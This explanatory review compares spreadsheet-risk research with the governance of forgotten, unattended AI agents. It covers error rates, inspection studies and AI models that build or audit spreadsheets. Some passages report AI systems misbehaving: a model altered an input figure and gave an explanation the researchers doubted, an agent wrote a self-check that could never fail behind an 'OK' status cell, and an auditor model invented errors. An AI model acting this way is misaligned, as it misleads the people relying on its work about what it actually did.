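# Lessons from spreadsheet risk research for forgotten long-running AI agents

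## Why spreadsheets and long-running AI agents are compared

A spreadsheet is a grid of cells containing data and formulas that calculate from it. For more than forty years, office workers have used spreadsheets for jobs that would otherwise have needed a programmer. An AI agent is a program in which an AI model reads information, decides what to do and acts through software tools such as email or a database. Organisations now run agents on a schedule, with nobody present when they start. Although the two technologies have little in common, they are compared because they enter an organisation and stay there in similar ways: an employee makes one to get through a task, tells hardly anyone and moves to another job, and the organisation keeps depending on it, or just keeps running it.

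Spreadsheets have been studied for far longer than long-running AI agents. Much of the research comes through the European Spreadsheet Risks Interest Group (EuSpRIG), which holds a yearly conference, keeps a public list of failures, and promotes methods to inventory, test, document, archive and control spreadsheets. *When Copilot Becomes Autopilot* (Sarkar, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses spreadsheets as its test case for generative AI in office work, partly because no other application in such wide use has had its errors studied for so long.

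### How an afternoon's spreadsheet becomes infrastructure

An end-user application is a spreadsheet, small database or script that staff outside the IT department build and use for real work. The idea was still fairly new in July 1982, when the Butler Cox Foundation's *End-User Computing* applied the phrase to people who are directly involved in developing and operating their own systems and are "largely responsible for their own applications and data". This means the IT department is not responsible for the application, so perhaps nobody is after the user leaves.

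Dependence on a spreadsheet grows in small steps. Suppose a finance assistant has to find out by Friday which departments have overspent. The IT department would need a few months to build a report, so the assistant pastes the figures into a workbook, adds formulas and has the answer that afternoon. The next month, the manager asks for it again. A colleague links another workbook to the file. By the end of the year a board paper depends on it, though nobody ever decided to adopt it as a system.

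*Spreadsheet Hell* (Murphy, 2008) collects real cases of companies depending on spreadsheets, reported by developers who work on them in large companies. Four workbooks that took three to twelve months to build were still in use after fourteen months to nine years, yet most published advice was about building spreadsheets. At one company, the monthly management reporting for 120 business units ran on a macro, a recorded sequence of Excel commands, that one member of the accounts team had put together. It took eight hours overnight and failed most months, and its owner did not welcome help. Companies keep such spreadsheets partly because they cost less than the alternatives. On one regulatory project, the spreadsheet cost £30,000, against an estimated £500,000 for a specialised product. These practitioners' anecdotes illustrate how dependence happens, but they don't show how common it is.

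Panko and Port (2013), in *End User Computing*, called end-user computing the "dark matter" of corporate IT, an image that later writers repeat. Astronomers infer dark matter from its gravity without seeing it; end-user computing is similarly enormous in quantity and importance, yet largely invisible to IT departments, researchers and management. Panko and Port counted errors, privacy violations and leaked trade secrets among the risks that organisations overlook. They also used the term "dark energy", which is quoted less often, for the important gains that the same applications support in decision-making, science and daily operations, and that an organisation would lose if it simply banned the applications.

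Spreadsheets are easy to overlook because an IT department's list of software records what the organisation has bought or installed. The list includes Excel but not the workbooks people make with it, which are documents in folders that nobody had to buy, install or get approved as projects. An auditor who starts from that list will miss them too. Murphy describes neither the IT department nor the business users as taking responsibility for spreadsheets, at least until Sarbanes-Oxley, the 2002 US law on company accounts and financial controls, drew attention to them. In *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure*, Thorne and Collins (2026) classified 121 publicly reported incidents, most of them from EuSpRIG's list, and concluded that organisations still treat spreadsheets as trivial office documents while using them to count votes, run payrolls and specify hospital ventilation.

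### What remains when an agent's author leaves

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, define an agent as software that connects to a language model, runs a loop that turns the model's output into actions, and has tools that act on its surroundings. A commercial coding assistant fits this definition, and so does a home-made script of a few dozen lines. Like a spreadsheet workbook, the script has no installer, so it doesn't appear in an inventory of installed products.

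Take an invented example. A purchasing clerk loses an hour every Monday to chasing suppliers whose deliveries are late, and sets up an agent to do it. At eight o'clock each Monday the agent reads the list of open orders, finds the overdue ones, and emails each supplier to ask for a new delivery date. This is a standing delegation, a task that an agent or other automation goes on carrying out until someone stops it. When the clerk leaves the company, five parts of the arrangement can stay behind:

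- The instruction, in whatever words the clerk last gave it.
- The trigger, which is the schedule, message or event that starts an agent without a person opening it. Here it is the Monday timetable.
- The credentials, meaning the keys, tokens or accounts that let the agent into the order list and the mailbox.
- The model, which usually belongs to an outside supplier.
- The memory, if the agent keeps notes between runs. The clerk may once have told it to leave a certain supplier alone until a strike was over.

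Whether the emails continue depends heavily on the agent's credentials. Canale and Soulis stress that the agents they study act with the rights of the user who runs them. If the clerk's agent runs under the clerk's own account, it will probably stop when the company closes that account. If it holds a separate key to a shared purchasing mailbox, the clerk's departure won't stop it.

The model an agent uses can change while everything else stays the same. In *Claude for Excel is Transformative for Basic Spreadsheet Modeling and Analysis*, Grossman and Hsu (2026) were testing Anthropic's AI add-in for Excel when Haiku, one of its three models, disappeared from the product partway through their study. Haiku had sometimes built workbooks with glaring errors, and the other two models had not. Grossman and Hsu were using the add-in themselves and noticed the change. It is reasonable to infer that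 a similar substitution could go unnoticed in an agent whose author has gone.

### The instruction without the purpose

In *Who Can Say No?*, a paper on who controls AI systems, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) describe an agent as a one-time instruction that keeps running. In their account, a person with a purpose writes an instruction, and the agent starts on its schedule or trigger, reads new information and acts. The agent stores the instruction but not the purpose, and it "keeps running after the person has moved on".

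The clerk wanted to keep the production line supplied during a shortage. Some months after the clerk leaves, the company decides that only account managers may contact suppliers about late orders, because the Monday emails have soured some relationships. The order list doesn't record this decision, so on Monday the agent finds the overdue orders and sends the emails.

If the clerk had written the purpose into the instruction, it would have helped a successor who happened to read it, but it would not in itself have stopped the emails. Somebody would still have had to give the agent the new policy, or give it access to the policy and tell it to check. Rosenbacke and colleagues would put the purpose where a person will come across it, in a register of the organisation's agents. Each entry would state the agent's purpose in one line, beside a named owner, a limit on permissions and an expiry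 date.

Rosenbacke and colleagues compare handing control to an agent with granting a power of attorney, which must be in writing, name a person, set limits and be revocable. They write that control handed to an agent has none of these four features. This is an overstatement, because the clerk's instruction is in writing and the credentials set some limits, but nobody remains who answers for the arrangement and would think to withdraw it. The argument is also conceptual. They do not measure how often an agent's purpose lapses, and three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions. The argument still holds up as a description of the mechanism, and by inference it also fits spreadsheets, where a formula can add 20 per cent to every cost without recording why somebody chose that figure.

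### Four ways of being forgotten

An agent can be forgotten in several ways, which need different remedies. In the table, "owner" means the named person who is responsible for an agent and has the authority to change or stop it.

| Condition | Meaning | The clerk's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Unregistered | In use but on no list | The clerk never mentions the agent to the IT department, and no register has an entry for it. |
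| Orphaned | Still enabled although its owner has left or changed jobs, or nobody ever named one | The clerk leaves in March. The emails go out the following Monday. |
| Outdated in purpose | Still running although the reason for it has gone | In June the company reserves supplier contact for account managers. The agent goes on emailing. |
| Dormant | Still enabled but not run for a stated period, such as 60 days | In September an administrator clears old timetables off a server, including the Monday one. The agent and its mailbox key stay in place, and by December it has not run for 60 days. |

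The conditions can occur together, but none implies another. The agent was unregistered from its first day, when it was doing useful work and its author sat a few feet away. Registration alone would not have kept it from becoming orphaned, because the entry could have gone on naming the clerk for years. A new owner who never read the instruction would not update its outdated purpose. A dormant agent is still a risk even though it sends no emails, because anyone who gets hold of its key can open the mailbox.

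Types of forgotten agent also differ in how an organisation could find them. It can identify dormant agents from a log of runs. If it keeps a register of agents, it can find many orphaned ones by checking their listed owners against the staff list. It has to search for unregistered agents. Agents with an outdated purpose are harder to identify, because a log of successful runs looks the same before and after the policy changes. Only a person who knows both the agent and the policy can recognise that the purpose is outdated.

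### Who has drawn the comparison

*Understanding and Evaluating Trust in Generative AI and Large Language Models* (Thorne, 2024) called the arrival of generative AI "analogous to the introduction of the spreadsheet". Both spread because they are affordable, flexible and usable for almost anything, and Thorne expected both to become entrenched while remaining a source of error. The paper also repeats the "dark matter" phrase. However, it examines whether people should trust formulas that AI writes for them, and does not cover agents that run unattended.

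EuSpRIG titled the proceedings of its July 2026 conference in London "Spreadsheets, AI Agents, Trust, and Governance". They include Grossman and Hsu's study. Judging by the sessions that IPFA, a project-finance association, highlighted for its members, the emphasis was still on using AI to make spreadsheets. IPFA's *EuSpRIG (European Spreadsheet Risks Interest Group) 2026 Annual Conference* lists a benchmark of AI reasoning on spreadsheet tasks, an evaluation of an AI tool for Excel-based analysis, and a talk on AI-generated financial commentary and its governance.

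Canale and Soulis treat agents as the newest form of shadow IT, technology that staff use without the IT department's approval, which they say is as old as end-user computing. They argue that agents will multiply faster than earlier kinds because an agent can write further scripts and automations, some of which are also agents. In their model, the total grows exponentially once these additions appear faster than the organisation retires them. They acknowledge that the model is based on assumptions, not measurements. Rosenbacke and colleagues list fifty older control mechanisms, from the jury to the dead man's handle that stops a train when its driver lets go, but do not include spreadsheet controls.

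The comparison between an organisation's forgotten spreadsheets and its forgotten AI agents is an inference from related work, and none of that work tests it.

### Whether it is correct, and whether anyone knows it exists

Murphy distinguished two spreadsheet problems that tend to be treated as one. The first is a workbook so badly built that nobody can understand or test it, which practitioners call a "frankensheet". The second is the way an organisation uses, shares and copies its workbooks, which can cause trouble even when each one is well built.

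Researchers have gathered plenty of evidence on spreadsheet errors through experiments and audits since the early 1990s, and Thorne and Collins summarise the usual result as errors in roughly one to five per cent of formula cells. They have much less evidence on whether anyone knows a given spreadsheet exists, because they cannot draw a fair sample from files that nobody has listed.

The record of failures only partly separates the two questions. Thorne and Collins place 32 of their 121 incidents in categories that do not require a calculation error. In one of these incidents, the Police Service of Northern Ireland answered an information request in 2023 with a workbook that had the details of all its staff on one tab. A file can therefore do serious harm even when its arithmetic is correct. But 15 of the 32 concern hidden data or mistaken sharing, and only ten fall under governance, the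 category that covers uncontrolled files and dependence on one person. These incidents were all recorded because something went wrong in public, so the record cannot include a forgotten spreadsheet that has not yet caused a scandal.

The clerk's agent would pass a test of correctness because it finds the right orders, counts the days properly and writes to the right people, but the company does not want the emails sent. Research on agents has a similar imbalance. Canale and Soulis observe that security researchers concentrate on what an attacker can make an agent do, and so assume that the organisation knows which agents it has.

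Research on how organisations lose track of spreadsheets probably applies better to AI agents than research on spreadsheet errors does. The rate at which people mistype formulas is a poor guide to a language model's mistakes, but the causes of losing track are much the same: agents, like spreadsheets, are easy to make, need nobody's approval, appear on no list of installed products, and have authors who will one day change jobs. This argument rests on similar circumstances and could be wrong. An organisation also has to find a forgotten system before it can decide what to do with it. Canale and Soulis cite a study of 27 shadow systems in which organisations, after discovering them, phased out some, replaced some, and kept others under the management of the IT department or the business unit.

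## Experiments on making errors and finding them

To count every mistake in a spreadsheet, a researcher has to know what a correct version looks like. In some laboratory experiments, researchers therefore give people a short written problem with a known answer and ask them to build a spreadsheet for it. In others, they give people a finished spreadsheet with known errors and record how many they find.

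### How often people get a cell wrong

The usual measure is the cell error rate, the share of a spreadsheet's cells where a mistake originates. Cells that only inherit a wrong number from another cell don't count. Panko (2016), in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, pooled 14 experiments in which 967 people worked alone on various tasks, and found an average rate of 3.9 per cent. Programmers make errors at a similar rate. In four large collections of code inspections, between 1.9 and 3.7 per cent of lines were wrong. Panko concludes that the errors come from people rather than spreadsheet software.

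Error rates in individual studies vary a lot around the average. Panko (2000), in *Spreadsheet Errors*, tabulated the earlier experiments, and the rates for people working alone range from 1.1 to 21 per cent. Part of the spread comes from how researchers counted. Some looked only at formula cells while others included every cell, and two studies recorded errors before people had a chance to correct them.

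Experience prevents fewer spreadsheet errors than one might expect. In 1987 Brown and Gould had nine experienced developers build 27 spreadsheets, and 63 per cent contained errors. Panko and Sprague later wrote the Wall task, a problem of about 130 words in which people price a bid to build a wall in either of two materials. The task was simple and needed no specialist knowledge, but 35 per cent of undergraduates got it wrong, as did 35 per cent of MBA students who had hardly ever built a spreadsheet at work. Among 17 MBA students with at least 250 hours of practice, 24 per cent got it wrong. The difference was not statistically significant, but with such a small group the experiment could easily have missed a real one.

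### From one wrong cell to a wrong result

An error rate of one to four per cent sounds tolerable until the cells depend on each other. Call the chance that any one formula is wrong *e*. The chance that it is right is 1 − *e*. If *n* formulas feed the final figure and mistakes occur independently, the chance that all of them are right is (1 − *e*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one error is:

P = 1 − (1 − *e*)^*n*

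| Formulas feeding the result | Chance of an error if *e* = 1% | Chance of an error if *e* = 3.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 22% | 63% |
| 100 | 63% | 98% |

People tend to underestimate how likely a spreadsheet is to contain an error. According to *Thinking is Bad* (Panko, 2008), many people who hear that 5 per cent of formulas are wrong put the chance of an error somewhere in the whole spreadsheet at 15 or 20 per cent. With 100 formulas, the chance is over 99 per cent. Keeping it below 5 per cent in a spreadsheet of that size would require an error rate of no more than about one formula in 2,000.

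The independence assumption is a simplification. An author who writes one wrong formula and copies it down fifty rows has made one mistake, so *n* should count only the original formulas, not the copies. An author who misunderstands the job may get five formulas wrong for the same reason, and some authors are more careful than others. Both effects concentrate errors in fewer spreadsheets, so more spreadsheets are free of errors than the independence assumption predicts. Two errors can also cancel each other out.

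The early experiments provide a rough check on the probability formula. Most of their spreadsheets had 25 to 50 cells, and 51 per cent contained errors, whereas a cell error rate of 3.9 per cent would predict 63 to 86 per cent. Part of the gap arises because some of those cells held no formulas and teams built some of the spreadsheets. The probability formula therefore probably overstates the risk in a small spreadsheet. This hardly matters in a large one, because with 1,000 separate formulas even an error rate of 0.5 per cent makes a mistake almost certain.

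### Slips, wrong reasoning and things left out

Panko and Halverson divided errors that produce wrong numbers into mechanical, logic and omission errors. A mechanical error is a slip, such as typing 50 for 500 or pointing a formula at the wrong cell. In a logic error, the person enters the formula they meant to enter, but they chose the wrong method or expressed the right one incorrectly. An omission is something that should be in the spreadsheet and isn't.

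In one of their experiments, 45 per cent of the errors were logic errors, 23 per cent mechanical and 31 per cent omissions. The Wall task produced 44 per cent logic errors, 3 per cent mechanical and 53 per cent omissions. Panko attributes this different mix to the wording of the problem, which mentions crews of two who work three eight-hour days. People forgot to multiply by the number of workers, days or hours. The mix evidently depends on the task, so these percentages can't be generalised. Leaving omissions out of Brown and Gould's results lowers the share of faulty spreadsheets considerably, from 63 to 44 per cent.

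Omissions are also the hardest errors to find. Panko gives rough detection rates of 85 to 99 per cent for slips, 40 to 60 per cent for wrong formulas, and about zero for errors in the overall model, which include omissions. In the Wall task, an inspector who goes through the cells one at a time can check that hours times wage equals labour cost, but no cell contains the second worker, and the total looks reasonable without him. To notice the omission, the inspector has to return to the original problem and work out what it requires. An inspector who misreads the problem in the same way as the author will still miss it.

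### How many errors people find

People are far better at writing a correct formula than at noticing an incorrect one. Across nine inspection experiments with more than 1,000 participants, Panko reports an average detection rate of about 60 per cent. In a 2004 study, Anderson gave experienced developers a spreadsheet with 14 planted errors, and detection varied widely between them. Seven of the errors were each found by fewer than 40 per cent of the developers, and three of those by fewer than 10 per cent. More than 40 per cent of the developers missed even the simplest errors, and nobody found all 14. Spreadsheet auditing software did worse, catching 27 per cent. In another experiment, by Galletta and colleagues, experienced inspectors worked faster than inexperienced ones but found no more errors.

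In Panko's own experiment, individuals found 63 per cent of the errors and teams of three found 83 per cent, with the largest gains on the most difficult errors. If three inspectors each had an independent 63 per cent chance of spotting any given error, they would together find 95 per cent. The shortfall suggests that inspectors tend to miss the same errors, as one would expect if some are hard for everyone to find.

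These detection rates can go into the compounding formula. Suppose somebody inspects a spreadsheet with 100 formulas and a cell error rate of 3.9 per cent, finds 60 per cent of the errors, and corrects them without making new ones. About 1.6 per cent of the formulas are still wrong, and the chance of a wrong result has fallen only from 98 to 79 per cent. A team that finds 83 per cent of the errors would reduce it to 49 per cent. Inspection is worth doing, but a large spreadsheet is still probably wrong after one careful read-through.

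### Why people doubt the results

People mostly think their own spreadsheets are fine. In an experiment by Panko and Featherman, students who had just built a spreadsheet estimated the chance that they had made an error. The median estimate was 10 per cent, but 86 per cent of the students had made one. When the researchers told the class this and asked who thought they were in the 14 per cent without errors, well over half raised their hands. Panko notes that researchers have also found overconfidence among experts in many fields, so the result is probably not limited to students.

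Panko explains the doubt by what people can observe of their own work. People building a spreadsheet notice and fix a few errors, and they take each fix as evidence that they are good at catching errors. They have no memory of the errors they did not notice. Someone who caught four errors and missed six remembers four successes, so the research sounds exaggerated. To make this worse, a wrong answer that comes quickly feels just like a right one, so people do not suspect it. Developers in an unpublished study told Panko that they did not see how their spreadsheets could contain an error after "so much time" testing. When he asked whether testing had taken 20 to 40 per cent of their working time, they typically answered that this would be crazy.

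The account is plausible and fits the students' raised hands, but the experiments provide stronger evidence for the overconfidence than for its cause. The account suggests that showing people their own record could help. Panko recommends something like the Personal Software Process, in which programmers log their work and errors in detail and are typically shocked by the results. Their reaction doesn't show that they become better calibrated or make fewer errors, which would need to be tested in a controlled trial. Panko insists that nobody should trust a remedy for spreadsheet errors until experiments have shown that it works, and the same standard ought to apply here.

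### AI systems that build spreadsheets

AI could change how often errors get into spreadsheets, how many of those errors are found, or both. On short problems, AI does seem to lower the error rate. Thorne (2025), in *Large Language Models for Spreadsheets*, gave the Wall task to about 20 models, and 16 got it right. In spring 2026, Grossman and Hsu found that the stronger models in Claude for Excel solved the Wall task and four other business problems. The Wall task has been in print since 1998, so its answer may have been in the models' training data. But the stronger models did just as well on one of the other problems, which had never been given to students and which Grossman and Hsu believe no model had seen before.

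The one exception was in a case about a power company, where the strongest model changed one of the input numbers, altering the answer in its sixth significant digit. When Grossman and Hsu asked why, the model replied that the change made the calculation more stable. They did not believe it, but remarked that someone without their training might have.

In *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability*, Poeltl, Yen and colleagues (2026) tested more than 20 agents, including recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic, on 101 longer tasks. The longest would take an experienced modeller an estimated 33 hours. The best agent, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in its Codex tool, passed 16 per cent of the tasks on a standard that covers both the numbers and the quality of the workbook. On the numbers alone, the best agent was right on 59 per cent of tasks of medium difficulty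 or above, and on 45 per cent of the hard ones.

The scoring is strict. An agent gets credit for the numbers only if it answers every question in a task correctly, and one task has 130 questions. The compounding formula implies that an agent can fail such a task even with a very low error rate per cell. Poeltl and colleagues report neither a cell error rate nor a human baseline, so we can't tell from their results whether people would have done better.

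They attributed only 13 per cent of the wrong attempts by the 12 Claude and GPT agents to faulty construction, and 85 per cent to misread instructions or a lack of professional judgement. One typical misreading was to pay staff a full month's salary twice a month. Among the eight weaker agents, faulty construction caused 47 per cent of the failures. In the older terms, better models seem to be eliminating mechanical errors but not errors of logic and omission, which human inspectors find hardest to catch. A spreadsheet built by AI could therefore contain fewer errors and still be harder to check.

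### AI systems that check spreadsheets

The evidence on finding errors is more mixed, and most of it concerns older models. Thorne planted 12 errors in a simple profit-and-loss sheet. The models found between two and all 12, and several overlooked formulas that left fixed costs out of the profit. On a harder set of formulas, models could score up to eight points for finding and fixing four errors, and the best model scored three.

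Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SpreadsheetBench 2*, tested models on a task closer to office work. They put errors into 100 financial workbooks, averaging 21 sheets each, and asked models to repair them without saying what the errors were or where. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the eight models, corrected about half of the cells that needed changing but fully repaired only 12 workbooks. The most common reasons for failure were looking at too little of the workbook and changing the wrong cells. Anthropic and its rivals have since released stronger models.

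An AI checker can also report errors that do not exist. Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues (2026), in *When Auditors Fabricate*, asked Gemini 3.0 Pro to find errors planted in written documents, not spreadsheets. It found 50 per cent of them when it read one document at a time and 60 per cent in small batches. In large batches it found 2.8 per cent and invented others. The result comes from one model and one way of giving it documents, but it is a reason to check an AI auditor's findings against the file.

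The closest evidence on the newest models comes from tests of reading. *GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) collects 70 questions that professionals might ask about a workbook. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, with fully correct answers in 38.3 per cent of attempts. The questions grew out of work in which AI models had already failed the professionals, so the score measures performance on deliberately hard questions, not everyday ones. Garre and colleagues examined four failures closely, and in all four the answer left out evidence that was in the file. When asked for the codes that identify housebound patients, GPT-6 Astra correctly listed three but missed the other five.

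Agents have trouble checking their own work, much as Panko's students did. Poeltl and colleagues describe an agent that forecast a figure as the average of the past five years, then added a check that the forecast lay between the lowest and highest of those years. The check could not fail, because an average always lies within that range. In dozens of workbooks, the overall status cell could show "OK" even when some of the checks behind it were broken.

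AI has therefore probably lowered the error rate for short, clearly stated problems, and it has changed which errors remain in long ones. It can also raise the detection rate, at least for simple errors in small sheets. These tests did not measure how well the newest models find planted errors in a large workbook.

### What carries over to agents, and what does not

People write instructions for AI agents much as they write formulas, so they probably judge the instructions just as badly. The purchasing clerk who rereads the Monday instruction can see whether the words are right, but is much less likely to notice that it lacks a rule for suppliers who have already agreed a new delivery date.

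A Microsoft study gives this some support. In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026) watched 24 people use two versions of a spreadsheet agent. One version asked clarifying questions before it started, and people stated 44 per cent of their requirements in reply. The other started work at once, and 41 per cent of the requirements emerged only after people had seen what it did. The finished workbooks were much alike, and the study did not count errors. But people evidently left much out of their first instruction and supplied it when a question or a disappointing result reminded them. When an agent runs on a schedule with nobody watching, its author gets neither reminder unless they read the results.

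The compounding formula may also apply to agents, with runs in place of cells. If an agent has a 1 per cent chance of making a mistake on any given Monday, and runs are independent, the chance of at least one mistake in 100 Mondays is 63 per cent. Independence is a worse assumption for runs than for formulas, however, because every run follows the same instruction. A missing rule may do no harm for a year and then cause the same mistake every week. Surveys would be needed to find out whether managers are overconfident about knowing which agents they have, since an author's overconfidence about an instruction is not evidence of that.

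None of these experiments measured forgetting, because the participants had the spreadsheet open in front of them and had been asked to work on it. The closest is a study of what happens to correct formulas when the table around them changes. In *Kale*, Coblenz, Yim and colleagues (2026) had 12 people edit tables in Google Sheets. In one task, participants added a column of project marks to a gradebook whose existing formula averaged the other projects. The formula did not pick up the new column, and ten of the 12 left it that way. Participants did better in some of the other tasks, and the group was small, with an average age of about 23. Still, a reasonable change elsewhere made a correct formula wrong without any warning that most participants noticed. All of this happened within an hour. To study forgetting, researchers would have to return a year later and find out who still relied on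 the average and whether anyone remembered where it came from.

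## Inspections and counts of spreadsheets in use

Experiments use small spreadsheets that people build for a researcher and never open again. To learn about the spreadsheets that organisations depend on, researchers have had to obtain real files. Some closely inspected a few dozen for errors. Others ran software over entire shared drives, which shows the number and age of the files but not whether the spreadsheets contain errors.

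### Two readings of the inspections

Panko combines six sets of inspections covering 85 spreadsheets. Inspectors found errors in 94 per cent of the spreadsheets. Commercial auditing firms did most of the inspections, spending several days on each file. Panko calls the research on spreadsheet errors "substantial, compelling, and unanimous".

Powell, Baker and Lawson (2008), of Dartmouth College's Tuck School of Business, are more cautious about the same record. Their paper, *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors*, examined an earlier version of Panko's table, which had 88 spreadsheets and an average cell error rate of 5.2 per cent. Three of the seven sources were unpublished, and most gave little or no information on what counted as an error or how the auditors had looked for one. The average was based on only 43 spreadsheets, 30 of them from one consultancy, Mercer. Its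 auditors had raised "issues" with 6.9 per cent of the distinct formulas (those that are not copies of another). An issue is a question for the developer and may not turn out to be an error. The auditors raised them on early versions, which went through six revisions on average before the models were finished. The average for the other 13 spreadsheets is about 1.3 per cent.

Panko had also left out the older inspections, on the grounds that auditing methods improved after 1995. Those inspections found fewer faulty files: 25 per cent in a study of 20 spreadsheets, about 30 per cent at a mining company, and 10.7 per cent of 273 small-business tax returns. There is some case for leaving them out. In the study of 20, a single auditor spent only about two hours on each file, too little time to find much. The tax figure is low because it counts only errors that meant more tax was due.

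Much of the remaining gap comes from differences in spreadsheet size. Baker, Powell and colleagues (2008), in *Comparison of Characteristics and Practices amongst Spreadsheet Users*, describe Mercer's 30 models as the largest it had studied in the preceding year. They averaged 2,182 distinct formulas. Ordinary business files are much smaller. Jansen (2015), in *Enron versus EUSES*, measured over 15,000 spreadsheets from the e-mails of Enron, an American energy company that went bankrupt in 2001. Those with formulas had a median of 14 distinct ones. If one formula in 500 were wrong, a model of Mercer's size would almost certainly contain an error, according to the compounding formula. A spreadsheet with 14 distinct formulas would have only a 13 per cent chance of containing an error, even if one formula in 100 were wrong.

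Panko's argument assumes long chains of calculation, with 25 or 100 cells feeding into one another, but only a minority of files contain such chains. Jansen found that a typical formula in the Enron files depends on three other cells, directly or indirectly, although one depends on more than 22,000. Panko also cites the huge total number of formulas in the Enron files, but a few giant workbooks account for much of that total.

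The Tuck group also inspected 50 working spreadsheets itself. *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets* (Powell, Lawson and Baker, 2007) reports errors in 0.8 to 1.8 per cent of formula cells, depending on the definition of an error. *An auditing protocol for spreadsheet models* (Powell, Baker and Lawson, 2008) describes the method. The auditors were students and recent graduates with about ten hours' training. They ran two auditing programs to flag risky cells, reviewed the formulas that the programs had not led them to, and tried different inputs. Because they could not ask the developers anything, they sometimes let a suspicious formula pass when they were not sure it was wrong, so the true error rate is probably somewhat higher.

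The two sides now give similar cell error rates and disagree mainly about how much those errors matter. Panko's 2016 table no longer includes Mercer's 6.9 per cent, and its rates range from 1.2 to 2.5 per cent.

### Errors that changed nothing

Powell and colleagues needed the developers' help to measure the effect of errors. They recruited five volunteers at each of five organisations, and each volunteer supplied one spreadsheet. Two researchers audited every spreadsheet independently, pooled their results, and took each suspicious item to the developer. Together they classified it as an error, a poor practice or no problem. The researchers then corrected each error and recorded how much the most important affected figure changed.

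The auditors raised 381 issues in 25 spreadsheets, and the developers confirmed 117 of them as errors. Correcting 47 of these errors changed no numbers. Nine spreadsheets had no errors and five had only errors with no effect, so correcting errors changed at least one number in each of the other 11.

| Organisation | Files with errors | Confirmed errors | Errors that changed a number |
|---|---|---|---|
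| Two large firms, one in finance and one in manufacturing | 8 of 10 | 40 | 25 |
| College | 3 of 5 | 70 | 41 |
| Consulting company | 5 of 5 | 7 | 4 |
| Small consulting company | 0 of 5 | 0 | 0 |

The number and size of errors varied widely between spreadsheets. Two of the college's files contained 66 of the 117 errors, while two others, from offices a few miles away, had none. The small consulting company's spreadsheets were so well designed and documented that Powell and colleagues called them works of art. Most errors with a measurable percentage effect changed the figure by less than 10 per cent, but four changed it by more than 100 per cent. The largest dollar error was $110.5 million, at one of the two large firms.

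Many of the harmless errors were formulas that pointed to the wrong cell, which happened to hold the same value as the right one. Suppose a formula should use this year's tax rate but points to last year's. The answer is correct while the rate stays at 20 per cent, but becomes wrong when the rate changes, even though nobody has touched the formula. Powell and colleagues measured each file once, so they could not see how many of the 47 errors stayed harmless. It is reasonable to infer that some would later produce wrong answers, and that they have more time to do so in a spreadsheet that is used for years after its author has left.

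The developers were often unsurprised by the errors. Some already knew that a formula "wasn't quite right" but saw that it gave the right answer. Others said that nobody used that part of the workbook any more. Powell and colleagues suggest that developers watch the figures that matter and neglect the rest, which would explain why so many of the surviving errors are trivial. Panko would reply that developers are poor judges of their own work, as his students were, and Powell and colleagues leave open whether the developers were right. Either way, the knowledge of which results still mattered was in the developer's head, and a successor who inherited the file would find that the abandoned parts looked much like the ones still in use.

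### What survives both readings

Even on the more reassuring evidence, 16 of 25 working spreadsheets contained errors. Powell and colleagues accept that no inspection of actual spreadsheets has shown errors to be rare or inconsequential, but they object to putting a precise figure on the errors. Panko accepts that errors are rare per cell. Both also report that people hardly test their spreadsheets. Most of the 25 developers had done no testing as such, and they most often blamed lack of time for the state of their files.

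Both sides also agree that inspection misses some errors. The Tuck auditors could check whether a formula did what it was supposed to do, but not whether the developer had understood the problem. They also had no practical way to check the input data, because most of it came with no record of its source. Their counts therefore leave out the errors that Powell and colleagues think may have the worst consequences.

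Powell and colleagues had the impression that organisations did not take the most care over the spreadsheets that carried the most risk. One of the best files they saw scheduled nurses and doctors at a medical practice, where the worst likely outcome was a double shift that somebody would notice. Some of the worst calculated a financial firm's tax liabilities, which ran into billions of dollars, and these files were hard to understand and prone to error. Powell and colleagues did not measure risk, and they mention that a survey of their own gave some support to the opposite view. Nothing in Panko's record contradicts their impression, but it is based on only 25 files. If they are right, an organisation can't assume that its important spreadsheets are sound because someone must have checked them.

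### Why the inspections missed orphaned files

Powell and colleagues asked their volunteers for spreadsheets that they had developed within the past twelve months and understood well, with no broken links to other files. These conditions were sensible, because somebody had to explain what each formula was meant to do. But an orphaned spreadsheet can hardly meet them, since it has no developer to volunteer it and may well be old and have broken links.

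The other inspections have a milder form of the same selection effect. A commercial audit starts when a client decides that a model is worth paying to check, and a tax inspection starts when a business submits its figures. The audit of 50 spreadsheets did not rely on the developers, but its sample was not random and it was not designed to find forgotten files. No inspection in either side's record set out to sample orphaned spreadsheets. By inference, tests of AI agents could be skewed in the same way if organisations submit only agents that somebody still looks after.

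It is hard to say in which direction this biases the results. Years of use might have removed the worst errors from an old spreadsheet, or its formulas might no longer match the business. The Enron e-mails show how errors can be removed through use. Schmitz and Jannach (2016), in *Finding Errors in the Enron Spreadsheet Corpus*, compared successive versions of the same files and read the accompanying messages. They identified 28 errors that had produced wrong numbers. In one case an employee wrote that a colleague had pointed out an error, and attached a new version in which the formula multiplied a different cell by 1,500. This method finds only errors that someone corrected, so it can't show how many went unnoticed. It does show that colleagues who use a spreadsheet and know whom to write to sometimes get it fixed. After the author has gone, people may still notice that a number looks wrong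 but have nobody to report it to.

Orphaned files would also be difficult to inspect. In *Enron's Spreadsheets and Related Emails*, Hermans and Murphy-Hill (2014) could not determine which Enron formulas were wrong, because they did not know what the people who wrote them had intended. They could only count the files in which Excel displayed an error message, for example because a formula divided by zero or referred to a cell that no longer existed. At least one such message appeared in 24 per cent of the files with formulas. This figure is not comparable with either side's error rates, because some of the messages are probably harmless and a formula can be badly wrong without producing one.

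### How many files there are

Drive scans avoid the selection effect because the software reads every file it can open, whether or not anyone remembers it. For *Spreadsheets in Financial Departments*, McDaid, MacRuairi and colleagues (2011) scanned the shared drives of two finance departments, one with about ten people and the other with up to 20. They found 69,824 spreadsheets and could analyse 65,806 of them. They did not scan the employees' own computers.

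The larger department, in a food wholesaler, had files going back to 1997. Between 600 and 1,000 files were last changed in each month from January 2010 until the scan in March 2011. Those months account for at most 15,000 of the department's 53,645 analysed files, so more than 70 per cent were last changed before 2010.

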